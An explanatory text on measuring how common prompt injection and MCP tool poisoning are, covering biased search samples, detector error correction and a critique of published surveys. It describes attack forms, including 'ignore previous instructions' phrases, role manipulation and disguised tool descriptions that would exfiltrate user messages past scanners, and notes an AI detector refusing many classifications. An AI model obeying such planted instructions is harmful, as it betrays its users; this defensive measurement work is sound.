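A biased sample may still be useful for comparisons. In 2021, a very large survey of Facebook users overestimated how many US adults had received a first dose of a Covid-19 vaccine, and a small random survey came closer. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) accepts that such surveys can get overall rates wrong but argues that they can still reveal relative patterns. In *Big data, big problems* (2021), researchers involved in the Facebook survey defended it on related grounds, objecting that Meng's correlation covers only sampling bias and can't show whether a survey is suitable for tracking trends.

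By the same logic, the consumer group could repeat its search every month. If the share of affected results doubled while r stayed constant, prevalence would have roughly doubled. But search companies change their ranking rules and remove malicious pages, and attackers learn how to rank higher. A falling share could mean fewer attacks or better filtering. The group would need evidence that r had stayed the same, which is hard to get without a random sample.

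### Estimating exposure instead

Search results are a poor sample of pages, but a survey can use them to estimate what people encounter when they search, such as the share of searches that return at least one affected page in the first ten results. The search engine's ranking doesn't bias this estimate, because it determines what users see.

Provos, Mavrommatis and colleagues (2008) measured exposure in this way for web pages that tried to install malware on visitors' computers. They found that about 1.3% of queries sent to Google returned at least one URL labelled as malicious. Two of them worked at Google and could study real users' queries. Outside researchers usually need a substitute, such as a log from people who have agreed to share their searches.

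Suppose the consumer group obtains such a log for shopping searches in May. It draws 500 searches at random, runs them on one search engine on 1 June and saves the first ten results of each. None of the 5,000 results carries the attack. Because the group sampled searches rather than individual results, the search is the independent unit, and the upper bound is 3/500, or 0.6% of searches.

Treating the 5,000 results as the sample size would give an upper limit of 0.06%, but results from the same search are not independent. An attacker who has learned to rank one affected page for "cheap trainers" may well have ranked a second. The lower figure would be justified only if no search could return more than one affected page. Then at most 0.6% of searches would have one affected result in ten, or 0.06% of all results.

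The group drew its 500 searches at random from a fixed log, and on a given day each search in that log either returns an affected page or does not. This is like drawing pages at random from an archive, even if one affected page appears under many queries. Common queries are more likely to enter the sample because they occur more often in the log, which is right for measuring how often users encounter the attack.

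If 5 of the 500 searches returned an affected page, the estimated share of affected searches would be 1%, with an exact 95% interval from about 0.3% to 2.3%. Those 5 searches might have returned 8 affected results in total, so the share of affected results would be 8 in 5,000, or 0.16%. Both are valid measures of exposure, so the group has to say which one it is reporting.

The number of results checked per query can greatly change the measured prevalence. *Reflected Search Poisoning for Illicit Promotion* (2024) used 3,368 Chinese city names as search queries to look for planted advertising for illicit goods and services. On Google, 46% of the queries returned such advertising in the first ten results, and 94% did in the first fifty. An AI agent that opens only the first three results is exposed differently from one that reads fifty, so a survey should check as many results as the agent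 or user it studies would read.

The results depend just as much on the choice of queries. The researchers chose city names because they had noticed that these attracted this advertising, so the 46% doesn't describe Google searches in general. Leontiadis and colleagues called their 218 drug queries a "representative list", but they constructed it themselves. Neither set was a random sample, so a confidence interval would not extend the result to other queries.

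*Reflected Search Poisoning for Illicit Promotion* also found planted advertising under harmless but very specific queries, such as one about the price of a particular brand's women's sports shoes. A list of popular queries would miss these. *What Users See* (2015), a study of the layout of search results, used about 500 popular and 500 rare queries for each search engine. On Google, 16 of the rare queries returned no results. If a survey measures how often a search leads to an attack, it should keep such searches in the denominator.

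If the group samples popular and rare queries separately, it has to weight each result by that type's share of all searches. Suppose it draws 250 searches of each type and finds affected pages for none of the popular ones and 5 of the rare ones, or 2%. If rare queries make up 60% of all shopping searches, the estimated exposure is 0.6 × 2%, or 1.2%.

Even a careful result applies only to one search engine, day, place and depth. A log of human searches may also be a poor guide to what AI shopping agents search for, because they write their own queries. To study these agents, the group could give one a random sample of real shopping tasks, record its searches and treat each task as the independent unit.

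### Partial remedies for estimating prevalence

A researcher who still wants to estimate prevalence from searches can reduce some of the bias.

Choosing search queries at random from a dictionary keeps researchers' preferences out of the choice of queries, but pages with more text match more queries. If researchers run 100 queries chosen at random from 1,000, a page that matches one of the 1,000 has a 10% chance of inclusion, while a page that matches 20 has about an 88% chance. Researchers could correct for this with weights if they knew how many of the 1,000 queries each page matches and if every search returned all its matches. If the search engine caps the number of results, its ranking still determines which pages enter the sample.

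On GitHub, researchers can split a broad search into narrower ones, for instance by programming language, until each returns fewer than 1,000 files. This gets around the cap on results but not the limit of 4,000 repositories or the gaps in indexing, so files that no query can reach still cannot be sampled.

Using a second search engine makes the sample less dependent on one company's rules. In the test with Chinese city names, Google and Bing returned large amounts of planted advertising, while Baidu and Sogou did not, possibly because they filtered it out. A survey that used only Baidu would have concluded that the problem hardly existed. However, combining engines doesn't produce a random sample, and it still misses pages that all of them leave out.

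**A random comparison sample.** If the group can get a random sample of shop pages, it can check how its search results differ from that sample in popularity, age or length. It can't easily measure r, because that requires affected pages in both samples. At a prevalence of 0.01%, the group would need about 150,000 random pages to expect 15 cases. With a random sample that large, it could estimate prevalence directly, without the search.

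Reweighting can correct for a sample that over-represents popular shops. Suppose 2,400 of the 3,000 results come from popular shops and 600 from obscure ones, while obscure shops account for 90% of the country's shop pages. If none of the sampled pages is affected, the estimate is zero with any weights, but the upper bound rises. The 600 clean pages from obscure shops give an upper bound of 0.5% on prevalence in that group. If all the attacks are there, overall prevalence could be as high as 0.9 × 0.5%, or 0.45%, compared with 0.1% without weighting. Even this bound assumes that the results are like random draws within each group. It is too low if the search engine also ranks affected pages lower among the obscure shops.

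**Capture-recapture.** Biologists use this method to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping. The same calculation can estimate how many affected pages two searches have missed. Suppose one search finds 40 affected pages, another finds 30, and 15 pages are in both. The second search has found 15 of the first one's 40 pages, or 37.5%. If it also found 37.5% of all affected pages, its 30 finds imply a total of 80:

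estimated total = 40 × 30/15 = 80

This works only if, on average, pages found by one search are no more or less likely to be found by the other. Two search engines that both favour well-linked pages will tend to find the same ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If the country has another 220 affected pages that neither search engine indexes, the true total is 300, and there would be no way to tell from the three counts.

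Such an estimate can depend heavily on which sources overlap, as the data of Khodayari and colleagues show. They found 285 affected hosts in Common Crawl, 1,700 through Censys and 155 through Shodan. These add up to 2,140, but the combined total is 2,042, so at most 98 hosts appear in more than one source. The published totals don't show which sources share them. If all 98 are in Common Crawl and one of the other two, comparing Common Crawl with the other two combined gives an estimate of 285 × 1,855/98, or about 5,400 affected hosts. If Censys and Shodan share all 98, Common Crawl overlaps with neither, and the formula gives no finite estimate.

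The estimate would be unreliable even if the exact overlap were known. A server that no page links to is hard to find for Common Crawl but not for Censys and Shodan, which makes the overlap too small and the estimate too high. The researchers also searched all three sources for the same list of phrases, so the estimate would leave out every injection that contained none of them.

Capture-recapture also can't give an estimate when neither search finds an affected page, because the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

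## Measuring the detector's errors and correcting the rate

The consumer group relies on its detector to identify the pages that carry the attack, whether it draws pages at random or takes them from a search engine. Suppose 10 pages in a million carry it. A detector with 90% sensitivity and 99.99% specificity would find 9 of them and wrongly flag about 100 of the 999,990 clean pages. Only 9 of the 109 flags, or 8%, would be correct, and a rate based on all the flags would be about 11 times the true rate.

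### False alarms at low prevalence

*A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the general formula. If Se is sensitivity, Sp is specificity and p is prevalence, then

precision = Se × p / [Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)]

With 10 cases per million and 90% sensitivity, specificity has to reach 99.9991% before half of the flags are genuine.

Current AI detectors fall far short of that in tests. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 38,675 pairs of web pages, each with one page containing an injection and the same page without it. The researchers tested 16 AI models and a small detector of their own on 9,175 of the pairs. On the HTML versions, their detector had the best overall score and wrongly flagged 1.35% of the clean pages. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the other models, wrongly flagged 14.3%.

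Half of the pages in this test carry an injection, so almost 99% of the small detector's flags are correct. If it had the same error rates on a million pages of which 10 carried an injection, it would raise about 13,500 false alarms, and fewer than one flag in 1,000 would be correct. The benchmark's clean pages are probably harder to classify than average, because a filter had already picked out most of them as suspicious. But even a false-alarm rate 100 times lower would produce 135 false alarms for the 10 affected pages.

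### Review in stages

Surveys therefore use a fast detector to select candidates and a slower one to make the final decision. Reviewers confirmed 43% of the phrase matches that Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl. Chen and colleagues kept a much smaller share of their candidates, which were 1.09 million distinct pages picked out by a classifier or a set of text patterns. They asked three AI models to judge each page twice and kept the 58,036 pages (5.3%) that received at least four of the six votes.

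Suppose a member of the consumer group reads the 109 flagged pages from the opening example, about one in 9,000 of all the pages. She recognises 95% of the genuine cases and wrongly accepts 2% of the false alarms, so on average she keeps 8.6 genuine pages and 2 false ones. Precision rises from 8% to 81%, but sensitivity falls from 90% to 85.5%.

Every additional stage loses more cases. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (Grossman and Cormack, 2021) makes this point about lawyers' searches for relevant documents in large collections. If a keyword search finds 70% of the relevant documents, software keeps 80% of those, and human reviewers keep 75% of what remains, the whole process finds 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 42%. The paper criticises vendors who report only the software's figure. A survey also needs to measure the sensitivity of its whole procedure, including cases lost because the download program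 cut pages short.

Reviewers may also tend to agree with the detector if they can see its decision. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its test of an AI judge, where the labelling form showed the judge's verdict. The consumer group can avoid this by mixing flagged and unflagged pages and hiding the flags from reviewers.

When an attack is rare, two reviewers can agree on almost every page and still disagree about most of the possible attacks. Suppose they read the same 1,000 random pages. Both accept 2 and both reject 992, while each accepts 3 that the other rejects. They agree on 99.4% of the pages, but on only 2 of the 8 that at least one of them considered an attack. A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

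kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Each reviewer accepts 0.5% of the pages. Two people accepting pages at random at that rate would agree on about 99.0% of them, so kappa is only about 0.4, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Experts disagree often enough to affect a count. Grossman and Cormack expect one expert, scored against a second expert's independent judgments, to reach about 65% recall and 65% precision. A majority vote of three experts might reach 75% on both. Judging whether a document is relevant to a lawsuit is probably harder than judging whether a text instructs an AI system, but reviewers of web pages will make mistakes too.

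### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If nobody can review the flags, the group can try to correct the rate with a formula. The flagged share consists of affected pages that the detector catches and clean pages that it wrongly flags:

flagged share = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

Solving this for p gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

p = (flagged share + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1)

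In the earlier example of 3,000 shop pages, the keyword search flagged 33, or 1.1%. With a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 99%, the formula reduces this to 0.135%, close to the true rate of 0.133% (4 in 3,000).

The result is this good only because the example supplies the error rates, which the group would have to estimate in practice. Suppose it tests the search on 1,000 pages known to be clean, and the search flags 10. The 95% interval for specificity runs from about 98.2% to 99.5%. The next table shows what the same 33 flags imply at different specificities in that range.

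| Assumed specificity | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|
| 98.2% | −0.96% |
| 98.9% | 0% |
| 99.0% | 0.14% |
| 99.1% | 0.27% |
| 99.5% | 0.81% |

The formula gives an impossible negative prevalence whenever the flagged share is below the assumed false-alarm rate, 1 − Sp. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the specificity for one catalogue of films was estimated from 3 labels, and three of the catalogue's four corrected rates were negative. Researchers often replace such results with zero, but that zero is not evidence that the condition is absent. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets the rate to zero whenever its classifier flags less than 3.2% of items, which is the false-alarm rate measured in testing (3 of 94).

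A single false positive in a validation study can more than halve the corrected prevalence. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) uses data on 225 pregnant participants in an East African health study, 12 of whom (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. In a separate validation study, the same type of rapid test had detected 208 of 221 infections and wrongly flagged 1 of 32 uninfected people. Correcting for these error rates gave a prevalence of 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Without the one false positive, the estimate would have been 5.7%.

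Rare attacks need far more validation data. Even if a detector raised no false alarms on 300,000 clean pages, by the rule of three its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 10 per million, which is the prevalence in the opening example. Someone would also have to check beforehand that all 300,000 pages were clean.

Low sensitivity also makes the correction less stable. The denominator, Se + Sp − 1, is called Youden's J, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that intervals can widen sharply when J is small. With 20% sensitivity and 99% specificity, J is 0.19, so the formula multiplies any chance error in the flagged share by about five. The error rates also have to apply to the survey's population. A specificity measured on news articles may be wrong for shop pages, which are full of harmless instructions such as "add to basket".

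The group can avoid estimating specificity by reading a random sample of its own flags to measure precision. Then

p = flagged share × precision/Se

For the 3,000 shop pages, the corrected rate is 1.1% × (3/33)/0.75, or 0.13%. The sample used to estimate precision has to come from the survey's own flagged pages because precision depends on prevalence. The formula also requires the sensitivity, which nobody can estimate from flagged pages alone.

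### What misses do to a zero

If reviewers read every flag and discard all the false alarms, the whole procedure has 100% specificity and its only errors are misses. Similarly, veterinary researchers usually assume perfect specificity when an infection is absent or rare, because they investigate every positive test (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024, *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*).

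Without such follow-up, false alarms can prevent a survey from recognising a true zero. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* considers a test with 98% specificity in a region where nobody has the disease. If health workers test 500 people and require 99% confidence that prevalence is below 1%, the region has only a 33% chance of passing.

With all false alarms removed, a random page produces a confirmed case only if it carries the attack and the detector catches it, which has a probability of p × Se. If none of n random pages produces a confirmed case, the rule of three applies to that product, so the 95% upper bound on prevalence is

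p < 3/(n × Se)

The official survey plan in *Lumpy skin disease epidemiological report IV* relies on this calculation. It is designed to detect lumpy skin disease, a viral infection of cattle, with 95% confidence if at least 3.5% of herds have it, using a blood test with an assumed sensitivity of 80%. The plan calls for 106 herds, close to the formula's result of 3/(0.035 × 0.8), or about 107. The test had detected 83% of infections in experiments but only 59% in a preliminary field study in Bulgaria. Later field trials in Serbia and North Macedonia found 75% to 80%, which the report cites in support of its assumption. If the sensitivity were 59%, negative results from all 106 herds would rule out only a prevalence of about 4.7% or more.

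For the consumer group's 3,000 random pages, a result of no confirmed cases would give these bounds.

| Sensitivity | 95% upper bound on prevalence |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10% |
| 75% | 0.13% |
| 50% | 0.20% |
| 20% | 0.50% |
| 10% | 1.0% |
| Unknown | None from this formula |

The Rogan-Gladen formula can't replace this bound, because when a detector with 100% specificity flags nothing, the formula gives a prevalence of zero whatever the sensitivity. *Catching One in Five* (2026) encountered this problem when an AI judge reported no defects in one set of conversations. It concludes that a near-zero rate from such a detector is uninformative about the true rate.

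In a search-ranked sample, affected pages are also r times as likely as other pages to be included, where r can be above or below 1. The bound then becomes about 3/(n × r × Se), and the group needs evidence for both r and Se.

Even a complete census can't prove absence if the detector misses cases. If a registry contains D poisoned servers and a detector with sensitivity Se misses each one independently, the chance of missing all of them is (1 − Se)^D. At 50% sensitivity, a census that finds none rules out five or more poisoned servers at 95% confidence, but not four. This result depends heavily on the misses being independent. If one attacker published 200 servers with the same disguised instruction, the detector might miss all 200.

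### Estimating sensitivity

**Planted cases.** The group can insert injections into downloaded copies of clean pages and run those copies through the whole procedure. Reviewers should not know which pages contain planted text. If the detector finds all 20 of 20 planted cases, the 95% lower bound on sensitivity is the value at which a perfect score has a 5% chance:

Se^20 = 0.05, and therefore Se = 0.05^(1/20), or about 86%

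Finding 18 of 20 shows only that sensitivity is above about 72%. To demonstrate 95%, the detector has to find 59 of 59.

If sensitivity is at its lower bound of 86%, finding no confirmed cases in 3,000 pages gives an upper bound on prevalence of 0.116%. But each bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so together they guarantee only 90% confidence. For 95% confidence overall, the group can calculate each bound at 97.5%. This lowers the bound on sensitivity to 83% and raises the bound on prevalence to 0.148%.

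These figures apply only to attacks like the planted ones. A detector built around the phrase "ignore previous instructions" will find 20 planted copies of it and may still miss an attack worded "new policy for AI visitors". Twenty versions of one template reveal much less about the detector than twenty unrelated attacks. *MIPIAD* (2026), a benchmark in English and Bangla, is a useful model. It places injections at the start, middle or end of emails, tables and other texts, and its test set uses attack categories absent from the training set. The group could similarly ask somebody who has not seen its phrase list to write the planted cases.

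**Independently found cases.** Real attacks from incident reports or another team's survey are less artificial than planted ones, but they can be used to measure a detector's sensitivity only if they were found without relying on the signs it uses. Khodayari and colleagues can't use the injections they found through Censys and Shodan to measure the sensitivity of their phrase list, because they searched both services for the same phrases. They cite a Palo Alto Networks report on injections that were obfuscated or appeared only dynamically. Such cases would be a better test, although reported attacks over-represent those that somebody noticed.

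**Random checks of unflagged units.** Reviewers can also read a random sample of the pages that the detector did not flag. Lawyers call the share of relevant items left among the unreviewed documents "elusion". If E is the share of unflagged pages that carry the attack, then

Se = confirmed cases/(confirmed cases + E × unflagged pages)

In principle, this method can find any attack that a human can recognise, including kinds that nobody thought to plant, but it needs a large sample. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" among lawyers on samples of 2,399 documents. Samples of that size estimate elusion to within two percentage points, which is far too imprecise for a rare attack.

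Suppose the group runs its detector on all 400,000 archived shop pages and confirms 40 cases. It then reads 2,399 random unflagged pages and finds no attack. The rule of three limits E, the share of unflagged pages that contain an attack, to 0.125%. That still allows up to about 500 missed pages, so sensitivity could be as low as 40/540, or 7%. To show that the detector found at least half of the affected pages, the group would have to read about 30,000 unflagged pages and find no attack. A random sample that large would give a useful estimate of prevalence without the detector.

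### Attack types and languages

A single sensitivity figure can also hide large differences between attacks. Chen and colleagues tested detectors on HTML and on Markdown, a plainer text format, after checking that the full injection appeared in both. Recall was 14 to 16 percentage points lower in Markdown than in HTML for attacks that override preferences, mention supposedly available tools or give the model a new role, but only 4 points lower for explicit orders to ignore previous instructions. Such orders make up 11% of the benchmark's attacks, so a test that planted only these would provide little information about the rest.

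Checking more than one format helps a detector find more attacks, but it also gives the detector more chances to raise a false alarm. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, found 73.7% of attacks in its best single format and 87.7% when a flag in any of three formats counted.

The mix of attacks changes over time. Among the distinct injections that Chen and colleagues collected from live websites, the share using role manipulation rose from 21% in the last quarter of 2025 to 35% in the third quarter of 2026. If a detector caught 60% of role manipulation attacks and 95% of all others, this shift would lower its overall sensitivity from about 88% to 83%. A survey that compares two dates should therefore measure sensitivity at both.

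The evidence is thinner for languages. Chen and colleagues include dozens of languages but don't report recall for each, and many have very few test cases. English appears in 8,350 of the 9,175 test injections and Hindi in 4. Finding all 4 would show only that a detector's sensitivity for Hindi was above 47%. *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues* (2026) studied jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its safety rules. It found that detectors fine-tuned for the task performed poorly in languages with little training data, while general-purpose GPT and Claude models performed consistently. Detectors of web injections may have the same weakness, and Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that their phrase list could miss injections in other languages.

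A survey shouldn't choose its search phrases based on the page's language. In 24% of the benchmark's pairs, the injection shares no language with the page, most often because the injection is in English and the page is not.

AI detectors sometimes refuse to answer, and they may do so more often for attacks. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to classify 42% of the attacked HTML pages and 18% of the clean ones. At those rates, a survey that left out refused pages would lose attacked pages more than twice as often as clean ones, so refused pages should go to a human reviewer.

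The benchmark probably makes detectors look more sensitive than they are on the open web. Most of its injections come from pages that a classifier or text pattern had already picked out, so it contains few of the attacks that both would miss.

### The MCP registry census

Kraishan's census of MCP servers shows how measured precision can change a survey's results and how hard it is to interpret a small check for misses. Of the 21,643 servers in the registry in August 2026, 17,190 named a usable GitHub repository, and he obtained code for 14,353. He fetched 248,817 files, at most 40 per repository and each up to 200 KB, giving priority to those that start the server or handle its tools.

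His scanner searched for eight kinds of weakness with 31 text patterns. It skipped comments and some harmless wording, such as a tool description that warns a model not to treat text as an instruction. It reported 4,719 findings on 2,183 servers.

Kraishan measured precision on 294 findings, 42 of each kind that the scanner had found, with no more than one per server. He shuffled them so that the rater would not judge all findings of one kind in a row, and he added 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing. A single rater assigned all 414 labels under written rules and counted undecidable findings as false alarms. With only one rater, Kraishan could not measure agreement between raters.

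He then multiplied each observed rate by the precision for that kind of weakness.

| Weakness | Servers flagged | Observed rate | Precision | Corrected rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network access without authentication | 1,373 | 9.57% | 0.71 | 6.83% (5.40–7.92%) |
| Software dependency without a fixed version | 425 | 2.96% | 0.93 | 2.75% (2.40–2.89%) |
| Unchecked requests to outside addresses | 191 | 1.33% | 0.71 | 0.95% (0.75–1.10%) |
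| Command injection | 152 | 1.06% | 0.17 | 0.18% (0.09–0.32%) |
| Excessive permissions | 127 | 0.88% | 0.24 | 0.21% (0.12–0.34%) |
| Insecure handling of passwords and keys | 99 | 0.69% | 0.38 | 0.26% (0.17–0.37%) |
| Forwarding a caller's credentials | 98 | 0.68% | 0.79 | 0.54% (0.44–0.60%) |

Command injection falls from 1.06% to 0.18% and from fourth place in the table to last, while credential forwarding rises from last to fourth. The scanner did better on weaknesses it could recognise from a few characters of code, such as a missing version number. To identify command injection, it would have had to determine whether text ever reached the part of the program that runs commands.

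The correction may lower the rates too much, because it multiplies rates that count servers by the precision of individual findings. Flagged servers had about two findings each on average, and a server with several findings of the same kind is affected if even one of them is real.

Misses are a larger uncertainty. Of the 120 unflagged files, 2 contained a real issue, both cases of credential forwarding. Kraishan reports this as a small miss rate of 1.7% (95% interval 0.5% to 5.9%), but that figure is the share of unflagged files with an issue, not the share of issues that the scanner missed.

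The difference is large because there are so many unflagged files. Kraishan says that the 120 files were "inspected" but doesn't say how he chose them. If they were a random sample, each represents about 2,000 files. The results in the table below are calculated from his figures, and he does not report them himself. The calculation assumes that 2,600 of the flagged files are affected, which is the number of findings multiplied by their pooled precision of 56%.

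| | Unflagged files with an issue | Files missed | Sensitivity per file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower end of the interval | 0.5% | about 1,100 | 70% |
| Estimate | 1.7% | about 4,100 | 39% |
| Upper end of the interval | 5.9% | about 14,600 | 15% |

On the central estimate, the scanner missed more affected files than it found, but the calculation is rough. Network access without authentication was by far the most common finding, and if its precision of 71% applied to all findings, the central estimate of sensitivity would be 45%. Some files may contain several findings, which would lower the estimate. If Kraishan chose files especially likely to contain weaknesses, the scanner missed fewer affected files than the table suggests.

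The table also doesn't give the sensitivity per server. Several missed files may belong to one server, and the scanner may have flagged that server because of another file. But if the missed files were scattered at random, about a quarter of all scanned servers would have at least one, since the average server has 17 files. This would greatly increase the corrected rate of 0.54% for credential forwarding.

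Kraishan also reports recall of 94% to 100% within the labelled sample. For credential forwarding, the rater confirmed 33 findings and found 2 misses, which gives 33/35, or 94%. But that calculation gives each missed file the same weight as a confirmed finding, although the rater had read only about one unflagged file in 2,000. Kraishan acknowledges that the scanner's recall in the whole population can't be determined because the true number of issues is unknown.

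A larger random check could narrow the uncertainty. To show that the scanner caught at least 90% of the affected files, reviewers would have to check about 2,600 randomly chosen unflagged files and find no issue in any of them. That result would imply that the scanner missed fewer than about 290 affected files, or 0.12% of the unflagged files. For tool poisoning, the one kind of weakness with no findings, it would be more practical to test the scanner on planted descriptions.

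## Interpreting a survey that finds nothing

Kraishan found tool poisoning in none of the 14,353 MCP servers he scanned, and he gives an upper bound of 0.027%. The figure is easy to reproduce. With no cases, the upper limit of the two-sided Wilson interval is

3.84/(n + 3.84) = 3.84/14,356.84 = 0.0268%

or about one server in 3,700. The arithmetic is correct, but the bound applies to tool poisoning in the registry only if the scanned servers represent the rest, the scanner could read their tool descriptions, and it would have recognised a poisoned one.

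### A sampling interval for a census

Kraishan calls his study a census because he scanned every server whose code he could obtain. The scan found tool poisoning in none of them, and that count has no sampling error. An interval estimate makes sense only if the scanned servers represent a larger population.

The surveyed servers could be treated as a sample from the process that produces servers. The bound would then apply to the chance that the next uploaded server is poisoned, but it would no longer hold if one attacker uploaded 50 servers in an evening.

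The scanned servers could also represent the whole registry of 21,643 servers. In that case the Wilson formula is too cautious, because it lacks a finite population correction. If the scanned servers were a random two thirds of the registry and the registry held three poisoned servers, the scan would miss all three only 3.8% of the time. The upper limit would therefore be two poisoned servers, or 0.009% of the registry.

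The scanned servers were not a random selection. Of the 7,290 that Kraishan could not scan, 4,453 had no usable GitHub repository and 2,548 pointed to a repository that no longer existed. The other 289 yielded no files, or GitHub blocked access to them. Someone who hides instructions in a tool has a reason not to publish the code, and a repository that GitHub deletes for malware also ends up in this group, although most of the missing repositories probably have innocent explanations. If six of the 7,290 servers were poisoned, fewer than one in 1,000, the rate for the whole registry would already be above 0.027%. With no assumption about the unscanned servers, the rate could be as high as 33.7%.

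### What the scanner could read

The scanner's patterns for tool poisoning apply only to tool descriptions, which it first had to extract from the source code. It recovered descriptions from 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories (32%), so it could not apply these patterns to the other 8,813.

Some of those repositories may offer no tools, but the scanner probably missed tools in others. Kraishan downloaded source code only in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, so the scanner could not have read the tools of a server written in Go. Li and Gao (2025) built a similar extraction program for *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* and acknowledge that it misses tools a server adds dynamically, for example in a loop.

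Kraishan's denominator leaves out servers without code, and for tool poisoning it should also leave out repositories without readable descriptions. With 4,238 repositories as the denominator, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.071% and the Wilson formula gives 0.091%. The Wilson bound is the one to compare with the published 0.027%, and it is 3.4 times as high. Counting repositories instead of servers makes little difference because the average repository supplied only 1.1 servers.

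Kraishan also could not measure the scanner's sensitivity, because he had no known cases of tool poisoning to test the patterns on. The table shows how the bound depends on the share of poisoned descriptions the scanner would catch among those it could read.

| Sensitivity | Rule of three, 4,238 repositories | Wilson, 4,238 repositories | Wilson, 14,353 servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.071% | 0.091% | 0.027% |
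| 50% | 0.14% | 0.18% | 0.054% |
| 10% | 0.71% | 0.91% | 0.27% |

The last column still counts unread descriptions as clean, so it is too low at every sensitivity.

The scanner's plausible sensitivity depends on how tool poisoning is defined. Its four patterns for tool poisoning match orders to override earlier instructions, orders to hide something from the user, orders to read credential files before acting, and attention-grabbing tags that contain an instruction. Published demonstrations use this kind of text, and the scanner may well catch nearly all of it. It would probably miss a description, written like ordinary documentation, that requires the "notes" field to contain the user's last three messages.

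Kraishan similarly writes that obfuscated instructions would evade the scanner and that his zero result limits only the prevalence of overt poisoning. A bound of 0.07% to 0.09% is reasonable for overt poisoning in readable descriptions. The census gives no bound for tool poisoning in general until somebody measures how much disguised poisoning the scanner catches.

### Why an earlier study reported 5.5%

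*Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) appears to contradict the census. Its abstract describes an evaluation of 1,899 servers and reports tool poisoning in 5.5%. At that rate, Kraishan's 14,353 servers would include almost 800 cases.

The 5.5% is a share of only a small sample of the 1,899 servers, because scanning for tool poisoning required installing each server with its passwords and supporting software.

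| Stage | Servers |
|---|---|
| Listed by Anthropic or found through GitHub code search | 1,899 |
| With at least ten stars on GitHub | 583 |
| Drawn at random for the scan | 83 |
| Scanned successfully | 73 |
| Flagged for potential tool poisoning | 4 |

Hasan and colleagues don't report how many servers the scanner flagged, but 4 is the only count that gives 5.5% of 73. The exact 95% interval for 4 in 73 is 1.5% to 13.4%, before allowing for scanner errors. Another ten scans failed, and depending on how many of those servers the scanner would have flagged, the share of the full sample could be anywhere from 4.8% to 16.9%.

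*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) repeats the wrong denominator, citing the study as finding tool poisoning in 5.5% of 1,899 servers. That would be about 104 servers, but the study found it in 4.

Two other surveys help explain the gap. Li and Gao searched tool descriptions from four public registries for variants of "ignore previous instruction" and tags such as "important", and flagged 18 servers. NorthEcho's *The MCP Threat Model Has a Blind Spot. 1,139 Servers Prove It* (2026), a report by an independent researcher, describes seven flagged servers, none of which he confirmed as tool poisoning.

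| | Hasan and colleagues | Li and Gao | NorthEcho | Kraishan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Servers listed in March 2025 | June and July 2025 | Published March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Source of servers | Anthropic's list and GitHub search, ten stars or more | Four public registries | A curated list, npm and GitHub topics | The official registry |
| Descriptions came from | Running servers | Source code | Source code | Source code |
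| Examined | 73 | About 31,000 | 1,139 | 4,238 repositories with descriptions |
| Flagged | 4 | 18 | 7 | 0 |
| Attacks after manual review | No review described | None reported | None | Nothing to review |

Chance can't explain the difference between 5.5% and zero, because even at 1.5%, the lower end of the interval, 4,238 repositories would contain about 64 cases. False alarms are the most likely explanation. Hasan and colleagues used Invariant Labs' mcp-scan, which was then so new that its makers had to fix a fault before 13 of the 73 scans would run. Their results section calls the flags "potential" tool poisoning, but the abstract omits "potential".

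In other surveys, many such flags turned out to be harmless. Two of NorthEcho's seven flags were for security tools whose descriptions quoted "ignore previous instructions" because they search for that phrase. One was for a test file, one was for text meant to protect a model from injections, and one was for an ordinary parameter description. The report doesn't explain the other two. AppSec Santa (2026), a software security site, ran mcp-scan and a scanner from Cisco on 33 servers and judged only 6 of 27 pattern detections to be genuine concerns. It describes Cisco's program as the pattern scanner, so the 27 detections may be little evidence of how mcp-scan performs.

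If all four flags that Hasan and colleagues report were false alarms, their result would be 0 of 73, with an upper bound of 4.0%, which is easily compatible with the census. If one was real, the exact 95% interval would start at 0.035%, which is compatible with the census's corrected bound of 0.07% to 0.09% but not with its published bound of 0.027%. If two were real, the interval would start at 0.33%, above both bounds, and some other difference between the studies would have to explain the gap.

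The count also depends on what qualifies as an attack. Li and Gao checked their 18 servers by hand and found that most were demonstrations, such as one that teaches people about vulnerable servers. Five were ordinary servers whose descriptions included instructions for the model to use another tool. For example, the description of one email tool included an instruction to mark messages as handled afterwards. Such instructions can cause trouble if two servers have tools with the same name, but nobody had planted this one as an attack. The count could therefore be 18, 5 or 0, depending on whether demonstrations and careless instructions qualify. Kraishan skipped files in test and demo folders, which would remove some of these cases before the scan.

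Whether the census disagrees with Li and Gao depends on the denominator. They flagged 18 of about 31,000 servers, a rate of 0.058%, which is more than twice Kraishan's published bound. At that rate, a sample of 14,353 servers would contain no match only about once in 4,000 tries. A sample of 4,238 repositories would contain none about 9% of the time, so with that denominator his zero would be only mildly surprising even if he had used their definition. This comparison is approximate because the four registries list some of the same servers.

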